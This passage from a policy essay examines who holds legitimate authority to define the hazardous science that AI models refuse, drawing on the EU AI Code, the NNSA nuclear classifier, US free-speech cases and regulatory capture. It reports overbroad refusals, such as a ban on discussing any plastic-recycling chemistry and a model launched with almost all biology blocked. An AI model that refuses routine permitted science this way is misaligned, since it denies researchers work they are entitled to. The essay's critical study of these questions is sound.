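| DualChem | None: CAISSI's remit is measurement | The subject, plus advice on scope and question types | No announced change in refusals |

The European case has the best democratic foundation. The elected Parliament and the member states' governments set the goal of reducing systemic risk when they passed the AI Act, as Scharpf would require. Independent chairs then drafted the Code in a process the Commission organised, and each company writes its own list of topics to refuse. A company can therefore fairly claim democratic backing for taking biological risk seriously, but not for blocking most of virology.

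Institute testing and DualChem give developers' restrictions little public authority, since neither involves a public decision about what a model should refuse. Sehwag writes that safeguards for dual-use chemistry would have to be balanced against beneficial uses, but no public body has decided how to do this. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. More tests of this kind would give officials better evidence, but they would still have to decide how to use it.

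The White House Accord on Superintelligence has the same gap. President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed this voluntary agreement, which covers biosecurity among other risks, on 6 October 2026. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, writes that it calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. But it largely leaves companies to design the safeguards and to judge when a risk is serious enough to act on.

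Panjabi wants officials to settle such judgments in advance. In 2023, when bird flu killed a girl in Cambodia and infected her father, he advised against alerting President Biden immediately because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. For AI, his triggers include evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used a model to overcome problems that previously needed an expert's judgment. Setting these triggers would be a real public decision, but Panjabi deliberately excludes a model merely answering a dangerous question, so his plan would not determine which questions a model should refuse.

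The nuclear list comes closest to meeting all of the argument's conditions. The NNSA has exceptional expertise and a legal role in controlling nuclear secrets, and Anthropic built the classifier from the agency's indicators. But the classifier can flag people who are discussing only public facts, over which the agency's authority is much less certain. Anthropic, rather than the NNSA, also decides how much traffic to monitor and what happens to a flagged user.

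The Brazilian engineer has a further complaint, because she cannot vote in American elections. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democratic states tend to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners. She is as exposed to nuclear war as anyone, so the NNSA's expertise gives her a reason to accept its judgment, but American democracy does not. If the agency marked ordinary reactor engineering as suspicious, she would have no American representative to complain to.

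Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria for legitimacy: an institution should avoid persistent serious injustice, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and act consistently with its own procedures and goals. The more of these it meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The nuclear list does well on the second criterion because a private company could not lawfully have assembled the same knowledge. DualChem does less well because universities and companies employ plenty of chemists who could write such questions, though they might not know which problems most concern the government.

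### Secret criteria

According to Placani, Raz's theory also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. That is difficult when the NNSA's indicators, UK AISI's high-risk tasks and the DualChem questions are all unpublished. A student whose conversation the nuclear classifier wrongly flags can't argue that an indicator is too broad, because she doesn't know what it is. Buchanan and Keohane see the same problem in institutions that withhold information about how they work, since outsiders then can't judge them by any standard.

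Publishing the indicators could be dangerous, though. A list of details that suggest weapons work would show someone trying to build a weapon which details matter and what to avoid mentioning.

Governments have faced this dilemma before and partly resolved it. In December 2011, an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Nature* and *Science* leave out details of two studies on how bird flu could start spreading between mammals. Scientists argued about the recommendation in public for months while the details stayed confidential. After reading revised versions of the papers, the board changed its advice, and both journals published in full in 2012. People outside the board could not see everything, but they knew what it had recommended and why, and the researchers could respond.

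Secret evidence against individuals raises a similar difficulty. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN Security Council's blacklists as global rules that can harm individuals. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on one of these lists, because the authorities had not told him the evidence against him or given him a proper hearing. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from that list. A flagged conversation usually matters much less than a frozen bank account, but banning a scientist from her main research tool might be serious enough to justify some form of independent review.

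The NNSA and Anthropic could disclose when they last revised the list, how many conversations the classifier flags in a year and how many of those flags are mistakes, all without revealing an indicator. Scientists who have security clearances but work for neither organisation could check whether the indicators are too broad. Anthropic's test results were a useful start, but they do not include an error rate for real conversations, the figure innocent users have most reason to want.

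Even then, most people would have to trust the reviewers' judgment. Placani doubts that people can ever know from Raz's conditions that an authority is legitimate. She argues that the conditions justify, at most, acting as if it were. People without a clearance may not be able to expect more than that for nuclear secrets. It is harder to accept in biology, where thousands of outside specialists could judge the criteria if they were allowed to see them.

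### Who was consulted

Much of the harm from a misplaced boundary falls on scientists. *Forbidden Science* (2025), a benchmark of dual-use questions, was created partly out of frustration with an Anthropic restriction that barred discussion of any chemical method for recycling plastic, on the grounds that the chemicals could also harm the environment. A chemist would probably have seen immediately that the restriction was too broad.

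The EU consulted most widely, with academics, civil society groups and companies all taking part in the Code's drafting process. But the CBRN entry names no field or technique, so a microbiologist would have found nothing in it about her work to dispute. The decisions that affect her come later, when each company writes its list of topics, and the Code does not require companies to consult working scientists about it.

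The nuclear list had far fewer contributors. Anthropic's account mentions only staff from the agency and the company. It doesn't mention reactor engineers, medical physicists or other civilian users who might have warned them about false alarms.

Chemists wrote and reviewed the DualChem questions, but their task was to make the questions realistic and judge how far each could serve harmful purposes, not to represent the laboratories that a refusal would affect. The government institutes also employ and consult scientists, and CAISSI's draft guidance on measuring uplift is open to public comment. This gives people a real opportunity to object, but the guidance covers how to measure a model's help, not which help to block.

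A broader process is possible. The US government invited public comments on a draft before publishing its 2010 guidance on how companies that make synthetic DNA should screen orders. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group writing the guidance had deep expertise in biology, public health, policy, national security and the new industry. With hindsight, he would also have invited people who understand logistics and how vendors deal with customers. He writes that the group was good at identifying worrying sequences but did much less to work out customers' intentions. AI developers now have the same difficulty judging intentions, and consulting more biologists would not be enough to solve it.

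*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a World Health Organization framework under which scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations share responsibility for biological risk. Scientists can share this responsibility without having a veto. They have careers and grants at stake, and they may underestimate the dangers of their own field. But they can often tell when a rule blocks routine work, and a body that never consults them will usually learn this only after people complain.

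### Persuasion and coercion in American law

Some critics fear that officials could use AI companies to suppress information that the government could not lawfully ban itself. The First Amendment restrains the US government, not private companies, so a company's freely chosen refusal to provide information is not censorship in the constitutional sense, but the same refusal could become unconstitutional if officials forced it.

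The Supreme Court explained the difference in May 2024 in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing certain legal breaches if the firm stopped insuring gun groups.

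The justices sided unanimously with the NRA. JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024) reports that an official may criticise a view forcefully and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not use state power to punish or suppress it. She also may not coerce a private party to do this for her. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* traces this principle to a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that put pressure on book distributors. Courts must ask whether a reasonable person would take the official's words as a threat in context, considering evidence including her tone and whether she has power over the company.

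The ruling did not establish that Vullo had broken the law. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) notes that the court assumed the NRA's allegations were true because a lower court had dismissed the suit before any trial. The appeals court dismissed the suit again in 2025, this time finding that Vullo had immunity.

The NNSA's partnership with Anthropic looks more like persuasion or expert help. The agency does not regulate the company, and Anthropic publicised the project and offered it as a model for others. CAISI's position is more delicate because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5. If a CAISI official suggested that Anthropic should block another area of biology, the company might take it as a threat even if the official didn't intend one. No evidence of such a request has emerged, but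 it is harder to be sure that cooperation is voluntary when the same department can halt a company's sales.

It is also uncertain how far *Vullo* would protect technical information. The case concerned a political group's advocacy, whereas instructions for growing a microbe express no opinion. American courts generally protect factual information as well as opinion, but the injunction in the *Progressive* case shows that a judge may make an exception for information about weapons.

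A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about officials who had urged social media companies to act against posts on Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The officials' agencies included the FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. According to AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech-Savvy Justice Barrett*, the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had already strengthened their policies independently.

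A scientist who sued the government over a chatbot's refusal would probably meet the same obstacle, because the leading companies restricted biology before public bodies asked them to. To win, she would have to show that officials' actions caused the refusal. The transfer argument requires almost the same proof. A company therefore can't consistently tell a court that a restriction was entirely its own choice and tell the public that the restriction carries the government's authority.

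Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, criticises the decision because it may leave government pressure unchallenged unless the companies themselves sue. AI developers might be reluctant to sue because they need the government's goodwill for licences and contracts. Users could then lose access to information because of official pressure that no court examines. This risk makes it more important for companies to disclose what officials have asked of them, as the EU Code already requires signatories to do in their reports to the AI Office.

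### Freedom of science in EU law

European law protects research more explicitly. Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research must be "free of constraint" and academic freedom must be respected. In 2020 the Court of Justice applied this article to a Hungarian law that had pushed the Central European University out of Budapest, and interpreted academic freedom to cover spreading knowledge as well as research.

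The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not directly oblige an American company to answer a Dutch virologist's question, and extending the freedom to do research to a right to help from a commercial chatbot would be a large step. But the Commission would have to respect Article 13 if it ordered a company to restrict a field of biology.

Under Article 52, the EU may limit this freedom, like other Charter rights, if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Preventing a biological attack is a legitimate aim. The legal basis could be harder to establish, because the court expects the law itself to define how far a limit goes. The two sentences on CBRN in the voluntary Code would be a weak legal basis for an order to block virology. The Commission would need to rely on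 its powers under the AI Act and explain why narrower measures, such as access for verified scientists, would not be enough.

EU lawmakers considered science when they wrote the Act. They exempted AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and promised in a recital to respect the freedom of science. The exemption won't help a scientist who uses a general-purpose model, since such models serve many other purposes.

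The EU's vague category has a legal advantage for the Commission as well as a drawback. Because companies choose the topics, the Commission avoids limiting research directly, and scientists have no official decision to challenge. A more precise public list would carry more authority and be much easier to challenge in court, which would help researchers with good reason to object.

### Whether companies need public authority at all

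The transfer argument is unnecessary if its first premise is false. A textbook publisher can leave out a chapter on explosives without asking a parliament, and readers who want the chapter can look elsewhere. On this view, an AI company may likewise decide what information its product contains and provides, and the NNSA's indicators are just useful expert advice.

American law gives this view some support. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court considered state laws that would have limited how social media companies moderate posts. According to the digital rights group EFF, the central question was whether platforms have their own First Amendment rights in choosing what to show. The court indicated that they do, at least when they create what Justice Elena Kagan called "expressive products". Kosseff notes, however, that it reserved final judgment on the laws.

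Applying this to AI is not straightforward, because a platform arranges what other people have written, whereas a chatbot generates new text that its developer has never seen. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. But even if a company has no constitutional right to restrict its model's answers, it may do so unless a law forbids it.

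A legal right to restrict knowledge also does not settle whether the restriction is fair to the people it affects, which depends largely on whether they have an alternative. Because models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse so few requests, no single American company controls access to this knowledge. A beginner with a simple question can easily switch models, but virologists who need the most capable research assistant have far fewer choices, and a weaker model that answers their questions may not meet their needs.

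Companies can reasonably defend their restrictions as a private choice while those restrictions differ and users can switch between companies. This defence weakens as public bodies make the restrictions more uniform. If all leading developers applied the same official list, a scientist it wrongly blocked could not turn to another leading developer, and the restriction would affect her much as a law does. The body that wrote the list would then owe her, as a lawmaker would, a legal basis for the rule, reasons she can examine as far as security allows, and a way to get a mistake corrected.

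## Regulatory capture, by industry and by the state's own interests

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body writes rules that mainly serve the companies it oversees, which can happen even if the body has a legal basis, expert staff and an open procedure. AI policy looks vulnerable to capture because a few developers build the leading models, employ many of the specialists and, in Britain and the United States, decide how much access government testers get. These conditions alone do not show that capture has happened.

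### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler founded the modern theory of regulatory capture in 1971, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep out new competitors.

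One of his examples was the truck weight limits that American states had set by the early 1930s, which protected roads but could also protect railways from a new rival. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. A hazard taxonomy could likewise be a technical standard with a sound public purpose that also hurts a competitor.

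Stigler found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where railways hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from road transport. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, which officials would have done even if they cared only about road damage.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that scholars since Stigler have been too quick to infer capture from the fact that an industry benefits. They define capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove capture, a critic needs an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move.

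Defining the public interest is the hardest of these. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can define it by the purposes written into law. This works fairly well in Europe, where the AI Act specifies which risks companies must reduce, but badly in the United States, where no comparable federal law specifies which biology or chemistry AI developers must restrict.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition of regulatory capture, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would include nearly all successful lobbying, even lobbying that improves a rule, so the stricter definition is more useful for judging a hazard taxonomy.

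Suppose a ministry is drafting a list of chemistry topics for models to refuse, and a developer asks it to leave out a family of industrial solvents. If officials check the developer's reasons with independent chemists and agree, this is ordinary consultation, even though the company benefits. If the ministry has no chemists and takes the developer's word, it depends on the industry's expertise and is easy to mislead, though the developer may still be right. It becomes capture if developers, wanting to keep their industrial customers, repeatedly win exclusions they know to be unsafe.

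Companies can exploit this dependence by withholding what they know about their models. They can also give officials more detail than anyone has time to check, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture" in 2010.

Officials may also come to share an industry's outlook without noticing. James Kwak, in Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new federal railway commission, because the older it got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

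### What capture would do to a hazard taxonomy

Different motives would distort a taxonomy in different ways.

| What companies want | Likely effect on the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Lower costs and fewer refused customers | Vague thresholds, narrow topic lists and exemptions for products already on sale |
| Higher costs for competitors | Requirements that only large developers, or only those that host their own models, can meet |
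| Less scrutiny of problems that are awkward to fix | Firm categories for CBRN and optional ones for harms such as discrimination |

Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive" capture, to distinguish it from the barriers to competition that worried Stigler. Corrosive capture makes definitions of hazardous knowledge too loose, while barriers to competition make them too strict. A critic who doesn't say in advance which kind to expect could find capture in any taxonomy.

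Experts on American AI policy have mostly worried about weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of those doubted that regulatory barriers mattered much when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Fifteen named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, 13 named lobbying and other direct advocacy, and nine named companies' control of information. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about the public interest, naming 14 different goals for regulation.

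In the more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed, and see AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the team searched news articles about large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of "corporate capture", similar to techniques used by the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence of what companies attempt, but weaker evidence of whether a rule changed as a result, which Carpenter and Moss would also want to know.

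The EU Code has some features one would expect from corrosive capture. It treats methods "accepted amongst providers" as best practice, and it lets companies use models already on the market as a baseline for safety. But published accounts of the lobbying focus on copyright and discrimination and do not trace these provisions to a company's request. Developers have also sometimes been strict where public rules were loose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, though no public text required it.

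The evidence that definitions burden rivals is weaker. Open-weight developers may struggle to meet the Code's requirement for safeguards that survive retraining, but there is a good public reason for it, since anyone can retrain a downloaded model. The Code also lets developers choose how to meet the requirement. A rule requiring every developer to screen conversations with a classifier would be more suspicious, because it would exclude open-weight models even if data filtering made them equally safe.

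A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want governments to turn their existing practices into law, because they would then have little to change while competitors had to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI had capability thresholds before the EU required them, which fits this account but also fits the innocent explanation that regulators copied the only working examples.

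### Lobbying over the EU Code

The prediction about attention has the most support, which comes from the drafting of the Code. In October 2024 the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced workshops where model providers could discuss the text directly with the chairs. The Commission said it was doing this because the Code was mainly addressed to these companies, and it promised to share high-level minutes with everyone taking part in the drafting.

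According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops on the EU AI Code of Practice. Some 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources told the campaigners that the promised minutes never arrived. The investigation also describes larger meetings where participants had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that the leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

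The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of workshops for providers. Still, it is reasonable to meet separately with the companies that must apply a rule, and unequal access isn't capture unless it distorts the result.

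The campaigners' best evidence of a distorted result concerns discrimination. In lobbying papers, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. This case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the AI Act provides a measure of the public interest by counting harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks, and the companies plainly sought the change.

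It remains uncertain whether their request caused the change. The drafters' explanation was that businesses building products on a model are better placed to prevent such harms. A joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) replied that the Act requires model providers to assess all systemic risks, whatever duties other businesses have. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament called the narrowing of the Act "dangerous" and "undemocratic". These objections show that the change was legally doubtful, but the drafters could have made it without any lobbying.

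Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcome the final Code's removal of the two-tier hierarchy. The improvement is smaller than they suggest, because the appendix still sets apart four risks that every signatory must analyse, and discrimination is not one of them. They conclude that the Commission mostly managed the drafting well, but that the process became less transparent in the last few months. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even some who praised the inclusive process thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Large companies can cope with short deadlines because they have big policy teams, so they would have had an advantage even without special workshops.

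None of these accounts shows that a company influenced the CBRN entry. CBRN was in the main group of risks from the start, and it became more prominent as other harms became less so. It would also have been a poor distraction for companies to choose, because blocking biology requests frustrates paying customers. The scale of a possible attack explains CBRN's place in the Code at least as well as company influence does.

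The Code's voluntary status gave companies further leverage. A civil society participant told the campaigners that the drafters would concede not everything but "enough to get them to sign". Meta threatened to stay out and did, which suggests that it did not get everything it wanted.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, about consultants hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award and that Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Insiders said that the consultants helped to summarise written comments for the drafters, a modest task but one in which points can be left out. A specialist in public management told the campaigners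 that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

### Access that companies can withdraw

The government testing institutes' dependence on AI developers is easier to demonstrate than their capture. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with the British and American institutes as voluntary, with the developers providing access to their systems. A company that disliked an institute's findings could give it less access to the next model. Companies can also choose which governments to work with. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only non-American government body to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, although France, Japan, India and several other countries have similar institutes.

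An institute that feared losing access might avoid embarrassing individual companies. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does avoid comparing developers, though there is also a security reason for this. The institute has still published unwelcome findings, and no developer is known to have cut off access in response. In the United States, the Trump administration, rather than a company, reportedly stopped the capability reports.

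The British government and the AI companies have other interests in common. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services all support the Alignment Project, a research programme run by UK AISI. The government also wants to use the companies' products. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, Fortune covered the news under the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. A government that hopes to improve public services with Claude has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whose model it is also testing. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position to get access to models because it can demand it by law.

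### Staff movement

People have moved between developers and the institutes in both directions. Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

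These moves could spread shared assumptions, such as the idea that hazards are measured with benchmarks and fixed with classifiers. They could also make officials reluctant to offend a future employer. But former insiders may be harder to fool, and not all of them favour light rules. Christiano, for example, was already well known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI policy, and some expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce.

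In September 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the European Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe as AI envoy. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) explains that campaign groups had raised possible conflicts of interest, including his chairmanship of a supervisory board. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman urges EU agencies to close revolving door gaps in conflict policies* reports that the Ombudsman has also advised EU agencies to give staff clear guidance and regular training on moves to the private sector.

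### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain announced a closer financial partnership with AI developers on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million, with up to two thirds coming from the companies.

| Contributor | Value | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
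| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research | No figure given | Research collaboration and scientific AI tools |

The companies have promised services rather than cash. The lab cannot spend OpenAI's credits on laboratory equipment or on a competitor's model, and the credits may cost OpenAI much less to provide than their stated value. The credits would still be useful to a lab that needs large amounts of computing.

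The lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccine and treatment development, so it has no role in deciding what models should refuse. Its funding is therefore not evidence that companies have captured a hazard taxonomy.

The risk could come later, if the government asks the lab's scientists which biology to restrict. The scientists would then be judging companies that supply their main research tools. The publicly funded lab would also depend on the developers for trusted access, because they could still decide which restrictions to lift for it. A scientific advisory committee will include members from industry, academia and the third sector. The Cabinet Office has not yet published the details, so it still has time to decide who should step aside when the committee discusses a funder's models.

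### Security agencies with interests of their own

Governments can also define hazardous knowledge in ways that serve their own interests. Carpenter and Moss focus on industry but accept that other groups, such as labour unions, can steer regulation away from the public interest. The idea is harder to apply to a security agency, which is part of the state and is supposed to protect the public, but also has its own mission, budget and secrets.

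An agency that helps define hazardous knowledge might make the definition too broad, because the public would blame it for an attack but not for a delayed vaccine. It might keep the criteria secret for longer than safety requires, or arrange looser rules for its own scientists. It might also favour domestic laboratories over equally careful foreign ones.

There is little sign that the NNSA's nuclear list is too broad. The classifier built from it raised no false alarms in preliminary tests, though outsiders cannot inspect the list. In other decisions, nationality affected who could use a model but not which knowledge counted as hazardous. The export controls of June 2026 cut off foreign nationals regardless of what they wanted to ask, and only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at its launch.

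Cryptography offers a precedent for a security agency shaping a technical standard to suit itself. In 2006 NIST, which now houses the American testing centre, approved a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Researchers showed the following year that whoever chose certain constants in the method could have built in a back door. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done so deliberately, and NIST then withdrew its support. Outside cryptographers could warn of the problem early because the standard was public, but outsiders could not examine a secret list of indicators in the same way.

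### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence of state leverage over an AI developer comes from a dispute over military use, not CBRN definitions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

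The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behaved was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

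The majority's reasoning could matter for hazardous knowledge. A developer that uses a classifier to restrict weapons science can change what its model will answer after a customer has come to rely on it. A defence laboratory might object to that power for the same reason the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's influence over Claude. The government could then press for a version without the restriction, or for a say in setting the rules.

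No public evidence shows that this dispute changed any definition of hazardous biology, chemistry or nuclear science. The dispute does show that the government can harm a developer that disagrees with it. A developer that has watched the case may accept an agency's suggestion about biology without being threatened. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts, but a smaller company might not be able to.

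### Safeguards against capture

Publishing conflicts of interest is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The AI Office has proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from a developer's financial and managerial influence. The European Commission reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed the system at the July 2026 workshop. The Commission chose participants partly for their experience evaluating models, so some of them probably helped design criteria by which the AI Office will later judge them.

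Those who write the tests should make the same kind of disclosure. SecureBio, for example, works for both developers and governments. Readers could better judge whether this affects its tests if they knew how much each client paid and whether any client had seen or commented on the questions. But most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence, and a regulator with only one possible supplier can do little about that supplier's conflict of interest, even if it is disclosed.

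Having several test writers would help with that and make shared blind spots less likely. But if developers choose and pay the writers, the writers might compete for business by being lenient. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat told the truth far more often when the researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The factories then polluted less. The AI Office could similarly collect fees from developers and assign evaluators itself, though with so few qualified organisations the assignments could not be very random.

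Outside scientific review is the only one of these measures that directly addresses the content of a definition. Reviewers could check whether an entry is too narrow to stop a dangerous project, which would help expose industry influence, or so broad that it blocks routine research, which would help expose an agency's excessive caution. For biology and chemistry, a public body could publish most topic headings and invite comments from scientists who receive no money from developers or security agencies. Reviewers of nuclear indicators would need clearances from the government, so their review would be a better check on Anthropic than on the NNSA.
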